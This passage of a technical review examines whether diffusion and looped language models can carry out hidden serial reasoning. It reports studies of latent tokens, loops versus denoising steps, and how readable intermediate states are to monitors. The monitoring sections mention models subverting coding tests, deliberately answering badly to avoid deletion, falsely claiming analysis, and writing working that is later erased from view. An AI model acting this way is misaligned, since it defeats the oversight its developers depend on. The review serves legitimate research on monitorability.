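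Engels and colleagues turn these predictions into an estimate of length by adding up, over all positions i,

expected length = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i. On a canvas of four positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the estimate would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.9 tokens. They varied the number of sentences in the prompt, and the estimate after one step stayed close to the final length. Two steps later it was almost exact. The model thus chooses a length before it chooses most of the words. But it can do so in one pass, from a prompt that states the number of sentences, so this isn't evidence of a calculation spread over many steps.

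The model also sometimes predicts a word before its position is settled. When it wrote a description of a function that checks brackets, "bracket" was a likely token at several neighbouring positions before it settled at one. On Collatz sequences, however, the model couldn't predict more than one number ahead. Each number in these sequences is half the previous one if that is even, and three times the previous one plus one if it is odd, as in 7, 22, 11, 34.

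The paper's observation is brief, but it is quite good evidence that denoising steps can build on one another. If the model can predict only one number ahead, it has to write each number on the canvas before it can get much further. A Collatz sequence leaves all its intermediate results in the finished text, so the calculation is serial but not hidden.

### The order in which tokens appear

Diffusion models can fill a canvas in any order, but in practice they often move roughly from left to right. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded which tokens DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted at each step in 100 responses for each of six kinds of task. They compared the order of acceptance with the order of the text using Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if the model always accepts tokens from left to right, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and negative if the model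 tends to work backwards.

| Task | Kendall's τ_b | Tokens accepted at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 25.5 |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 23.0 |
| Writing code from a description (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| JSON, a format for structured data | −0.04 | 8.5 |

The model tends to fill in tokens from left to right except in JSON, where it can predict much of the punctuation and many of the field names from the start. The tendency is stronger across larger blocks of text. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens of the mathematics responses into blocks, τ_b was 0.59 for blocks of four and 0.91 for blocks of 64. The model therefore works through a solution roughly from beginning to end, but fills in each stretch in a mixed order. Some of this apparent disorder arises because the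 sampler accepts many tokens in the same step, so their order cannot be measured.

Code can be written even further from reading order, so the finished program can mislead readers about how the model wrote it. In one of Engels and colleagues' examples, DiffusionGemma wrote a function's name first, then its main loop, then the variables and comments that come before the loop. This pattern recurred in many of their coding prompts.

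Asaria and colleagues also counted how often the sampler dropped a token it had already accepted. This happened in 380 of the 600 responses, with an average of 7.5 reversals per response and a median of 2. These counts include cases where the sampler later restored the same token, so they don't measure how often the model switched to a different one. The sampler accepted tokens in only 3 to 17 rounds per response, depending on the task, which leaves limited room for long chains of revision.

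The left-to-right tendency probably comes in part from choosing positions by confidence, because a token next to finished text is usually easier to predict than one surrounded by noise or masks. *SetCommit* (2026) points out that in masked models, the positions with the highest confidence can cluster in a short span, even though the tokens there still depend on neighbours that the model hasn't filled in. If the sampler accepts the whole cluster in one step, the model can't work out one of those tokens from another. A canvas may therefore go through many steps in total but get only one or two in the span where the dependent reasoning takes place.

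### Working space within one pass

Masked diffusion models do well on puzzles such as Sudoku partly because of work they do in parallel within a single pass, so their success alone doesn't show that they reason over many steps. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) notes that a masked model computes hidden states at every masked position, although the sampler fills only a few of them at each step. Attention runs in both directions, so the position that the sampler is about to fill can use the hidden states of the others. The paper calls these other positions latent tokens.

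In Sudoku, for example, the right digit for one empty cell often depends on what could go in the empty cells around it. In a single pass, the model can compute the options for those surrounding cells and use them to choose the digit, while leaving the surrounding cells masked.

To measure the benefit, He and colleagues trained a second model in which masked positions can't attend to one another. Both models filled one token per step and chose positions by confidence, so they took the same number of steps. Without latent tokens, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes. They had to train the two models separately, so the latent tokens may have helped during training as well as generation.

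A third design avoids that problem by having each masked position attend only to the masks placed before it. This let He and colleagues change the number of latent tokens after training by rearranging the model's input. More latent tokens improved accuracy in most of their tests, although a model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles showed no strong trend. On ordinary web text, latent tokens lowered the perplexity of the model's generated text from about 48 to 40, while a standard masked model scored 36.5.

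Latent tokens can also improve accuracy without diffusion. He et al. trained a left-to-right model to predict all the remaining tokens at once, then used only its prediction for the next one. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 53.6% on Sudoku and from 54.7% to 68.8% on Zebra puzzles. The number of steps stayed the same, so the gains can't have come from a longer chain of steps.

On large 36 × 36 Sudoku grids, adding latent tokens improved results only when training graded the predictions at those positions. When training graded only the next token, adding them made results worse. The theorems about padded transformers show that blank positions add power if the weights are right, but here training didn't find such weights without grading the extra positions. LOTUS benefited from its blank positions even when training graded only the final answer, but it also looped over them six times.

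Latent tokens are a form of hidden reasoning, since nothing they compute has to appear as text. They add parallel computation to a pass without adding sequential steps, and a plain masked model discards their hidden states when the pass ends. DiffusionGemma might carry some of this computation forward in its self-conditioning vectors, but the experiments on latent tokens don't cover such models.

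### Tests that forbid written reasoning

A more direct way to measure hidden reasoning is to let a model write only its answer and see how hard a problem it can still solve. When Lu and colleagues did this with Huginn, it got only about 5% of GSM8K right. *Think Fast* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate how difficult a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought. It expresses the result as a time horizon, a scale that rates tasks by how long they take a person.

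In their June 2026 paper, Engels and colleagues suggest, as future work, running this benchmark on DiffusionGemma and testing it on problems that need several dependent steps, such as questions where one fact is needed to look up the next. Autoregressive models do much worse on such problems when they can't write out their working, although newer models are improving. If DiffusionGemma's denoising steps served as a hidden chain of thought, it should do much better than Gemma 4 on these problems.

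DiffusionGemma's scores without thinking don't fill this gap. In that mode the model skips the separate reasoning section but still writes 829 tokens on average, enough to include a worked solution. Even on GSM8K it writes 298 tokens, more than a full canvas.

The test would also need changes to suit a diffusion model. An autoregressive model limited to a one-token answer has a single pass to find it. DiffusionGemma would have up to 48 passes over 256 positions, nearly all of which would end up as padding. As in the "Gold" example, it could write its working in those positions and overwrite it before the end. A tester who saw only the final answer would record this as reasoning without text.

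To tell the possibilities apart, researchers could save the canvas after every step and run the same problems with different step limits. Problems with one-token answers would be best, because extra steps could not help just by making an answer's digits agree. Using the same weights to write one token at a time would give a single-pass baseline. If accuracy rose well above that baseline with more steps, the steps would be doing serial work. The saved canvases could then help show whether the model had written that work down and erased it or had carried it in its vectors.

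## Models that loop and denoise at once

Huginn and DiffusionGemma differ in size, training data and training method, so any difference in how they use repetition may be unrelated to looping or denoising. Some newer models both loop and denoise, so researchers can keep the weights fixed, change the number of loops or denoising steps, and see whether one can replace the other. In these models the two are partly interchangeable. More loops or more steps make individual predictions more accurate, but only more steps stop tokens chosen at the same time from contradicting one another.

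### A sampler that drafts ahead

The first of these hybrids needed no new training. Huginn normally finishes all 32 loops for one token before it starts the next. Geiping, Yang and Su gave it a sampler based on diffusion forcing, a method in which later positions in a sequence are noisier than earlier ones. Each step of the sampler works as follows:

1. The prelude reads the text so far, including draft tokens, and computes the input vectors e.
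2. The recurrent block updates the latent states of all unfinished positions in parallel, usually four times.
3. The coda decodes each state, and the sampler draws a new draft token from it.
4. The sampler freezes the earliest positions once their states have almost stopped changing.
5. It adds a random state for the next position.

If every position gets 32 loops in total, then at the end of a step the newest position has had four loops, the one before it eight, and so on back to the eighth, which is finished. Because Huginn processes these eight positions in parallel, it completes a token every four loops instead of every 32. The prelude and coda together take about as much computation as one loop, so the time per token falls from about 33 loops to 5, a possible speed-up of 6.6 times. The total computation rises by about a fifth, because the prelude and coda run eight times for each token.

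| Benchmark | One token at a time, 32 loops | Diffusion-forcing sampler | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.77% | 42.08% | 4.4 times |
| MATH500 | 17.60% | 18.00% | 4.7 times |
| HumanEval | 22.56% | 20.12% | 4.8 times |
| MBPP | 31.60% | 31.00% | 4.6 times |

The 2.4-point loss on HumanEval is four of its 164 problems. Speculative decoding, an established technique in which a model uses little compute to draft several tokens and then checks them, had the same HumanEval score. On GSM8K, it ran less than half as fast as the new sampler.

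The sampler works only with looped models that have three properties. The first is input injection, where the model receives e at every loop. If an earlier draft token changes from "cat" to "dog", the later states can then adjust to the new word without starting again. COCONUT lacks this property because its hidden state replaces the input, so there is no separate e to update. Geiping, Yang and Su say that COCONUT would need retraining to keep its hidden state and input separate.

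Second, the coda must be able to decode a state roughly correctly before the loops are finished. Models always trained with the same number of loops may not be able to do this. Third, it helps if different loops can share stored attention keys and values, though this is not essential. Huginn scores about as well on GSM8K when it keeps only the latest keys and values for each position.

Sharing the cache also creates the long hidden path described earlier, in which an early loop on one token uses the results of a late loop on another. With ordinary decoding and one stored set per position, that path could reach about 32,000 loops over 1,000 tokens. Because the new sampler works on more tokens in parallel, it runs only about 4,000 loops in sequence to write the same text, and its hidden serial computation can be no longer than that.

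### Whether Huginn is already a diffusion model

Geiping, Yang and Su conclude that models like Huginn are effectively continuous diffusion models with an unusual training objective. Some of their evidence supports this, especially the sampler working without retraining. Adding noise to the states during generation also helped when the sampler ran few loops per step, although Huginn never trained with such noise.

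Huginn resembles a diffusion model mostly in how it generates text. Its training loss is computed only on the prediction after the last loop, so its intermediate states don't have to match any noise level. Theorems that assume a perfectly learned score function therefore don't apply to it.

Huginn also remains causal, as Geiping, Yang and Su acknowledge. Its drafts can change, but information only flows from left to right, so a later token can't correct an earlier one. Huginn couldn't do what DiffusionGemma did when it changed a 9 to an 8 after working out the square roots further along the canvas. When Geiping, Yang and Su tried starting several new positions per step, accuracy fell and speed barely improved, because each position still had to wait for those before it.

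They also show that if the recurrent block always brings nearby states closer together, the sampler reaches the same text as ordinary decoding. In that ideal case, it does the same calculation in a different order. The sampler's success is good evidence that a sampling method can transfer from diffusion to looped models, but it is little evidence about whether a text diffusion model uses its steps as Huginn uses its loops.

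### Loops inside a denoising step

Other teams started from diffusion models and added loops within each denoising step. The canvas stays the same while the model loops, and each loop passes its full hidden states to the next. The sampler then chooses tokens, and the next denoising step starts from the new canvas without the hidden states.

*Looped Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents LoopMDM, a masked diffusion model that repeats only its second and third layers and runs the others once. With 12 loops, a 12-layer model runs 12 + 11 × 2 = 34 layers per denoising step. During training, the researchers choose the number of loops at random and compute the loss on the prediction after the last loop.

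*Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (Utpala, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same design for a model that, like DiffusionGemma, starts from random tokens. The model has no self-conditioning, however.

A much larger example comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *dLoop* (which shares some authors with the paper on Prophet). They fine-tuned LLaDA to repeat six layers in the middle of its stack. Before each extra loop, the model combines the previous loop's output H with the output E of the layers before the loop,

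next input = H × D + δ ⊙ (E × B)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. D, δ and B are learned. D multiplies each number in the hidden state by a factor between 0 and 1, so repeated loops can't amplify the old state along this path. E reminds the model of the current canvas, much as e does in Huginn.

LoopMDM does not repeat the input at each loop. Lee and colleagues report that "input injection" made the model worse, but they use the term to mean adding random noise to the mask symbol's embedding. That is closer to Huginn's noisy starting state than to its repeated input, so the result doesn't conflict with dLoop.

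Carballo-Castro, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models*, loop an entire small network and grade its predictions after every loop. They designed their experiments to test whether loops can replace denoising steps.

| Model | Size | Layers that loop | Carried between loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopMDM, language | 170 million parameters, 12 layers | 2 | Hidden states |
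| LoopMDM, mathematics | 125 million, 14 layers | 2 | Hidden states |
| Looped uniform diffusion | 170 million, 12 layers | 2 | Hidden states |
| dLoop | 8 billion, 32 layers | 6 | Hidden states, plus E |
| Carballo-Castro and colleagues | 10.8 million for the 6-layer Sudoku model | All | Hidden states |

If the canvas counts as readable, these loops increase opaque serial depth only within a denoising step. Two extra loops increase dLoop's opaque serial depth from 32 layers to 44, regardless of the number of denoising steps.

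### Two kinds of error

Carballo-Castro and colleagues explain the difference between loops and steps by splitting a sampler's error into two parts. When the sampler fills several positions at once, it draws each token independently from the model's prediction q. If p is the true joint distribution of those tokens given the canvas, the error is

KL(p ‖ product of the qᵢ) = [sum of H(pᵢ) − H(p)] + sum of KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

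KL measures how far one distribution is from another, H is entropy, and pᵢ is the true distribution at position i alone. The first part, in brackets, is the error from treating dependent tokens as independent, and the second is the error from wrong predictions at individual positions.

In the "New Angeles" example, suppose New York and Los Angeles are equally likely. A perfect model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. Drawing both words at once still produces a mismatched pair half the time, and the error is 1 bit. Extra loops can't remove this error because the prediction for each position is already correct. An extra denoising step can, because the model then predicts the second word given the first. If the model instead gave "New" 90%, this would add 0.74 bits of error, which more loops could reduce.

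To test this, Carballo-Castro and colleagues made Sudoku boards with several solutions, so they could calculate the true probabilities exactly. They fixed a random order for filling the cells. Going from one loop to five reduced the second kind of error by a factor of 6 to 43, and further loops added little. With eight denoising steps, the share of boards completed without a violation rose from 14% to 36%, while perfect predictions would have reached only 41% with the same schedule. With 16 steps, it rose from 30% to 65%, against a limit of 70%.

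Adding more loops could not get past those limits, because the remaining error came from filling in dependent cells at the same time. Loops therefore can't fully replace denoising steps when a text could continue in several ways.

Extra steps can partly replace loops, though. An ordinary Sudoku has only one solution, so the first kind of error is zero, yet going from 5 steps to 40 without loops still raised the share of puzzles solved from 65.2% to 95.8%. The extra steps must have helped by letting the model write some correct digits and use them to predict the rest. Five loops in each of five steps reached 93.6%, using 25 passes instead of 40. Adding loops at 40 steps raised the score to 98.0%. On these puzzles, a model can do much of the same computation either in hidden states or by writing on the canvas, where an observer could see it.

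### Comparing loops and steps at equal cost

Each loop adds computation to a step, so an improvement at a fixed number of steps doesn't show that loops are a better use of computation than additional steps. Lee and colleagues published enough results to compare them. The table gives the perplexity of text that LoopMDM generated (lower is better).

| Loops per step | 64 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
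|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no loops | 116.7 | 84.7 | 79.4 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 116.7 | 82.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 | 43.9 |
| 6 | 105.6 | 76.8 | 64.1 | 49.2 | 39.2 |
| 12 | 99.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 | 48.2 | 38.5 |

Loops lower perplexity in every column, but a step with 12 loops takes about twice as much computation as a step with one, according to the calculation by Utpala and colleagues for a model of the same size. LoopMDM could therefore use about the same computation to run one loop and twice as many steps. This lowers perplexity from 99.1 to 82.7 when the looped model runs 64 steps, from 68.2 to 67.4 at 128, from 56.5 to 53.1 at 256, and from 48.2 to 43.9 at 512. Lee and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves. The difference at 128 steps is within the variation between runs, but in the other three cases extra steps clearly helped more than extra loops. Fluent text scores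 well on perplexity, however, so these results are little evidence about reasoning.

The results for uniform diffusion have the same limitation. Utpala and colleagues found that loops lowered the perplexity of generated text by up to 9.8% at the same number of steps, but six loops required 48% more inference compute. They also tried a sampler that puts some noise back after each prediction, so the model has more chances to correct itself. With this sampler, looping helped less, and its benefit shrank as the number of steps grew. Revising tokens during sampling apparently provides some of the same benefit as looping.

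Loops look more useful on reasoning tasks. When Carballo-Castro and colleagues held the number of passes constant, they found that loops could be more effective than denoising steps on their puzzles, and that loops raised the best score the model could reach.

The dLoop results show that a loop can improve accuracy without replacing many denoising steps. The first speed column gives the number of tokens written per denoising step, which can be calculated from the adjusted figures that Li and colleagues report. The second adjusts for the compute the loops use.

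| Extra loops | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | GSM8K tokens per step | GSM8K tokens per full pass's worth of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.98% | 25.37% | 8.77 | 8.77 |
| 1 | 78.01% | 27.17% | 9.16 | 7.71 |
| 2 | 79.15% | 27.37% | 9.31 | 6.77 |
| 3 | 78.17% | 26.17% | 9.44 | 6.04 |

Two extra loops raise dLoop's GSM8K accuracy by about four points. They also let the sampler accept slightly more tokens per step, which reduces the number of steps by about 6%. But each step takes 37.5% more computation, so generation is slower overall. Li and colleagues present looping as a way to speed up diffusion models, and dLoop is faster than some competing methods at similar or better accuracy. But it is faster still with no extra loops, so its speed must come mainly from its fine-tuning and sampler.

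Li and colleagues also varied the number of steps by changing how confident the model had to be before the sampler accepted a token. With one extra loop, increasing the steps from 22 to 56 hardly changed GSM8K accuracy, which went from 78.3% to 78.5%. On MATH, increasing them from 31 to 55 raised accuracy from 27.0% to 30.0%, a larger gain than any number of extra loops gave. Extra steps and extra loops evidently have different effects in this model. But because all these runs included an extra loop, they don't show whether more steps could have brought the model without loops up to the same GSM8K score.

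*CoRe* (2026) describes a diffusion model that can revisit the same noise level several times, each time taking its previous token probabilities as input. In one experiment, adding loops and adding steps gave nearly the same score when the total number of passes was equal. With 128 passes, 32 steps of two loops scored 0.6550 and 64 ordinary steps scored 0.6556. With 256 passes, 32 steps of four loops scored 0.6598 and 128 ordinary steps scored 0.6592.

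These loops pass on token probabilities, not hidden states, so they resemble DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning more than the loops in LoopMDM or dLoop do. This might be why they gained nothing over ordinary steps, but the task and the training also differed. An experiment that passed hidden states through one loop and probabilities through an otherwise identical loop would help clarify the effect of each.

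In *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026), loops improved image quality more than additional denoising steps did for the same compute, in settings from 25 to 50 steps. *Loop4D* (2026) reports a similar advantage for video, although using more than two loops brought no consistent gain. Neither result transfers easily to text, where the sampler has to choose definite tokens and can choose ones that are inconsistent with each other.

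### Where the extra computation happens

Li and colleagues tested the positions at which a loop's updates affect the output. They ran one extra loop, then restored the earlier hidden states at some positions before running the remaining layers. Undoing the loop at positions that were still masked changed the model's top choice for 47.8% of the tokens they examined, compared with 19.4% for prompt positions and 10.4% for tokens already written.

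They then repeated the intervention at every step while the model answered 700 GSM8K questions.

| Where the model keeps the extra loop's work | Accuracy | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 74.43% | 24.62 |
| Masked positions only | 73.14% | 24.96 |
| Prompt and written tokens only | 71.43% | 26.10 |
| Nowhere | 70.86% | 26.81 |

Most of the improvement remains when the model keeps only the work done at masked positions. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that masked positions serve as hidden working space within a pass. However, the differences are small, with only 12 questions separating the middle two rows.

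The rollback experiments give more direct evidence than most studies of hidden reasoning, because they change the hidden states and measure the effect on the answer. But the experiments don't show what the states contain. The model could be working out an intermediate result or just making its predictions at neighbouring positions more consistent.

Li and colleagues favour the explanation that loops settle uncertain predictions. They examined the 43 of 300 validation problems that took more than 32 steps without an extra loop. Adding one raised accuracy on these problems from 69.8% to 88.4% and cut the average number of steps from 38.4 to 31.9. The model's top choices also changed less often from one step to the next. Some of this improvement may come from how they selected the problems, because a group chosen for taking unusually many steps would probably take fewer after almost any change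 to the model.

Uniform diffusion offers another view of the same process. Since no mask shows which tokens are noise, the model has to judge how well each token fits its context. Let K be the vocabulary size, α the probability that a token escaped replacement, and π the probability of the visible token given its context. The odds that the token is original are

K × α/(1 − α) × π

With a vocabulary of 50,257 and half the tokens replaced, a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in its context is about 98% likely to be original, while one with a one-in-a-million chance is about 5% likely to be. Utpala and colleagues found that the model could tell original from replaced tokens quite well after a single loop. Between 93% and 94% of the improvement from further loops came from better guesses at what the replaced tokens had been.

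These gains were largest at intermediate noise levels, as Lee and colleagues also found for masked diffusion. At the start of generation, the canvas contains little information the model can use, and near the end few tokens are still uncertain. Utpala and colleagues tried training with more loops on noisier inputs, but this did worse than choosing the number of loops at random. Both teams' models can also stop looping once the hidden states barely change. Stopping early reduced LoopMDM's average from 12 loops to about five with little loss of quality.

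### Reasoning tasks and ordinary text

On ordinary text, LoopMDM reached the same prediction loss as an unlooped model with 2.3 to 3.3 times less training computation, depending on the dataset, and the looped uniform model needed 2.7 to 3.3 times less. These gains are in learning to predict text and don't show that either model reasons for longer.

LoopMDM's results on nine general benchmarks are weaker. Its average rose from 40.0% to 41.4% with 12 loops, but most of this came from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, where accuracy rose by 10.8 points. The other eight improved by only about 0.3 points on average, and OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 30.8% to 28.0%. On BoolQ, the model was already 7.2 points ahead with a single loop, so most of that gain came from how it was trained rather than from repeating layers when it answered.

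Lee and colleagues found a clearer benefit in mathematics. They trained small models on 11.8 million problems with solutions written as Python programs. With 16 loops, LoopMDM scored up to 8.5 points higher on GSM8K than an ordinary model of the same size. Carballo-Castro and colleagues report much larger gains on Countdown. With three starting numbers and ten denoising steps, three loops raised the success rate from 59.4% to 92.4%. With five numbers and 30 steps, ten loops raised it from 15.6% to 56.4%.

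dLoop's gain depends on the task. In the main results, it scored 76.3% on GSM8K, against 72.6% for the original LLaDA, but both models scored 32.2% on MATH. Some of the GSM8K difference could come from fine-tuning rather than looping. Li and colleagues also chose which layers to loop by comparing 11 options on 400 of the GSM8K test problems, which probably inflates that score slightly. Utpala and colleagues tested their uniform model on multiple-choice questions and left a fuller comparison on reasoning to future work. In their tests, looping made almost no difference on the mathematics set.

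### Loops compared with extra layers

Lee and colleagues tested whether loops help only because they make the network deeper. They compared their 14-layer LoopMDM with an ordinary 21-layer model that used the same computation per training step. LoopMDM scored 2.7 points higher on GSM8K with eight loops and 3.4 points higher with 16. They conclude that repeating layers works better than adding them.

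But the two models have the same average depth only in training, when LoopMDM averages 4.5 loops. When answering questions, LoopMDM runs 28 layers per step with eight loops and 44 with 16, while the ordinary model always runs 21. The ordinary model's lower score could be due to less depth. Comparing LoopMDM with ordinary models of 28 and 44 layers would be a much better test of whether repetition itself helps.

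Carballo-Castro and colleagues compared looped models with unlooped models of the same effective depth. On Countdown with four numbers, three layers looped five times scored 70.2%, about the same as 15 separate layers (69.4%). Three layers looped ten times scored 74.4%, while 30 separate layers scored 69.6%. On Sudoku with five denoising steps, six layers looped five times solved 93.6% of the puzzles, compared with 77.8% for 30 separate layers.

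These results suggest that looping can be better than adding layers, but two other differences could explain the advantage. The looped models were trained to make a useful prediction after every loop, which gave them more guidance. They also had a fifth to a tenth as many parameters to fit to small sets of puzzles. On Countdown, going from 15 to 30 separate layers added only 0.2 points, so the deepest ordinary models may have trained badly.

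Loops differ from denoising steps even if a loop is worth no more than an extra layer. Loops and layers both let the model compute for longer before it chooses a token, and both pass on full hidden states. A denoising step makes the sampler choose tokens before the model computes further. If loops help at a fixed number of denoising steps, this is evidence that the model can use more depth within a pass, but not that loops do anything extra layers couldn't.

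A Sudoku experiment by Lee and colleagues shows this need for depth within a pass. They made a one-layer model fill in the cells from left to right, so it couldn't start with the easy ones. Without loops it solved 10.9% of the puzzles. In an example puzzle, a looped version made 24 errors with one loop, 7 with two and none with three. The model already filled one cell per step, so smaller steps were not possible. Because a plain masked model can't go back to correct an early mistake, it had to get each digit right the first time, and the additional loops gave it more computation to do so.

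## Whether the intermediate states can be read

Loops and denoising steps can both lengthen a model's calculation, but the calculation is hidden only if nobody can read its intermediate states. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means that someone can understand a snapshot of the model's state, from algorithmic transparency, which means that they can use the snapshots to work out how the model reached its output.

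A model's intermediate states can be readable without revealing its reasoning. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a diffusion model's canvas contains "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can tell that the model changed its best guess, but not why.

### What DiffusionGemma's vectors contain

The canvas passed between DiffusionGemma's steps consists of ordinary tokens, so the self-conditioning vectors are the part that is hard to read. Engels and colleagues tested how much of the vectors' content the model needs. Before the sampler turned the predictions into vectors, they kept only the k most probable tokens at each position, or those with a probability of at least p. They left the probabilities of these tokens unchanged and divided the remaining probability equally among the rest of the vocabulary.

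Suppose that at one position the model assigns 70% probability to "eight" and 20% to "nine", with the remaining 10% spread over thousands of other tokens. With p = 0.03, the new vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "eight", plus 0.2 times that of "nine", plus 0.1 times the average of nearly all the other embeddings. That average is almost the same at every position, so it carries no information about which of the other tokens the model preferred.

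Keeping eight tokens per position was enough for the altered model to match the unaltered model's scores on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A threshold of 0.03 was also enough. Eight tokens amount to at most 144 bits plus their probabilities, a tiny part of what a full vector can hold.

These scores are averages, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restriction fails on particular problems. The model could also think at length, so it could do much of its reasoning in the finished text of earlier canvases. The restriction might therefore harm calculations confined to one canvas without much effect on the scores. A better test of hidden reasoning would be to run the restricted model on problems that need several dependent steps but have short answers.

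The remaining tokens could still be a code, with words standing for something other than their usual meaning. To check this, Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They ran all 48 steps on each canvas and compared the tokens that the restrictions would keep with the finished text. A token counted as interpretable if it met any of these conditions:

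- It was the final token at the same position.
- It was a final token up to ten positions away.
- Its embedding was among the 50 closest to that of the final token at the same position.
- It was similar in this way to a final token nearby.

With the threshold of 0.03, more than 85% of the tokens met one of the conditions even at the first steps. (One chart caption gives the threshold as 0.3, apparently by mistake.) The top-eight rule left many tokens unexplained, especially late in the process, when the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are improbable. Engels and colleagues think these improbable tokens may be noise but can't rule out that they carry opaque reasoning. The threshold removes most of them without lowering the scores, so they don't seem necessary for performance on these benchmarks.

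The matching rules are fairly broad, accepting any of 21 final tokens and up to 1,050 neighbours. These make up only about 0.4% of the vocabulary, so random tokens would rarely match, but a comma or "the" would match almost any passage. Comparing the same tokens with an unrelated response would show how much of the 85% comes from common words.

A match doesn't rule out hidden work either. In the "Gold" task, DiffusionGemma apparently used a 3 and then erased it. These rules would probably count that 3 as similar to a nearby token, because other digits surround it. The count is therefore good evidence that the vectors hold recognisable guesses about the text, but weaker evidence that the model does nothing else with those guesses.

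### What a monitor can learn from the finished text

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could learn as much from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning and answers as from Gemma 4's. They used three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues had developed:

- Intervention: the testers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If this affects the model's behaviour, the monitor has to detect the change in its reasoning.
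- Process: every solution to a problem uses one of a few known theorems, and the monitor has to find evidence of one in the response.
- Outcome: the testers know something about how the model must have produced its output. If a programming task is impossible but the code passes the tests, for example, the model must have subverted them. The monitor has to find evidence of this.

The two models were about equally easy to monitor on the six of twelve datasets that the comparison covers. The comparison excludes five others because at least one model responded too little to the changed prompt. One of those five tests whether a model deliberately answers badly to avoid deletion. The sixth excluded dataset tests whether a model falsely claims to have analysed a missing chart, which DiffusionGemma never did. The remaining datasets mostly concern hints and theorems, so they provide little evidence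 about deliberate deception.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test, which probably made it harder to monitor. But it generates its canvases autoregressively, one after another, so its long responses were probably easier to monitor than a single canvas would be.

The monitors saw only the finished text, so their success doesn't show that the intermediate states are readable. Engels and colleagues suspect that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons in ways that don't appear in the text. They propose new tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning and suggest also giving monitors the most probable intermediate tokens. With those tokens, a diffusion model might even be easier to monitor than a similar autoregressive one.

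### Why mixtures of tokens are easier to read

The logit lens treats a hidden state as if the model had to produce a token from it immediately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this assumes the state is already in the format the output layer expects. States in the middle of a network may use a very different format, in which case the lens gives misleading or meaningless words.

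DiffusionGemma's sampler builds its vectors from token probabilities, so anyone running the model can look up those probabilities instead of guessing how to translate the vectors. Engels and colleagues point out that the softmax and the multiplication by the embedding matrix both pull each vector towards the directions of actual tokens. Huginn and COCONUT feed their hidden states straight into the next pass without these steps, so the states don't have to resemble any token's embedding.

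This projection alone doesn't guarantee that the states can be read, because small differences in probability across thousands of unlikely tokens could in principle encode a lot of information, as the earlier argument about exact arithmetic showed. The restriction experiments matter because they removed those differences without lowering the scores.

Training probably explains why DiffusionGemma doesn't rely on them. Ordinary denoising training scores each pass on how well it predicts human text, so the output of every step should be a guess at readable text. On this basis, Brown-Cohen and colleagues roughly rank diffusion models' intermediate steps as more interpretable than the chains of thought of models trained by reinforcement learning. They rank mixtures of tokens below both and continuous thoughts lower still.

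Their argument depends on the model being trained one step at a time. If developers ran several steps before grading the text, training would also shape the early outputs to be useful to later steps, whether or not people could read them. LLaDA's pre-training fits the one-step condition well, but DiffusionGemma's second training stage, which rewards good responses, fits it less well.

The advantage also applies only between passes. Engels and colleagues had trouble getting the logit lens to work on the layers inside a denoising step, where nothing turns the hidden states into mixtures of tokens.

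### Decoding continuous thoughts

COCONUT's thoughts don't go through such a projection, but researchers can sometimes read them anyway. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied COCONUT and CODI, with versions of each built on GPT-2 and on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Every model produced six thoughts per question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their continuous thoughts. On the logic puzzles ProntoQA and ProsQA, cutting the thoughts short, even to none, almost never changed the answer. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. They also trained models to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts, using the same data for all three modes. COCONUT trained this way scored the same on both sets of puzzles with or without thoughts.

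This is strong evidence against the claim that COCONUT solves these puzzles by searching through its thoughts. The model might still search while reading the question, or when all its thoughts are available, but it doesn't need the thoughts to reach the answer, so decoding them would reveal little about how it does so.

For school mathematics, however, the models did need some of their thoughts. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A written solution would calculate 30 minutes for the crosswords, then 40 for the sudokus, then 70 in total. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output matrix to COCONUT's thoughts, the top predictions included 30, 40 and 70 in that order, with a few unhelpful symbols between them.

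They searched for complete solutions like this among the ten most likely tokens for each thought. In the GPT-2 version of COCONUT, they found the standard solution for 54% of the correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let the search take numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% when both were allowed, but only 8% to 17% without numbers from the question, because their thoughts mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

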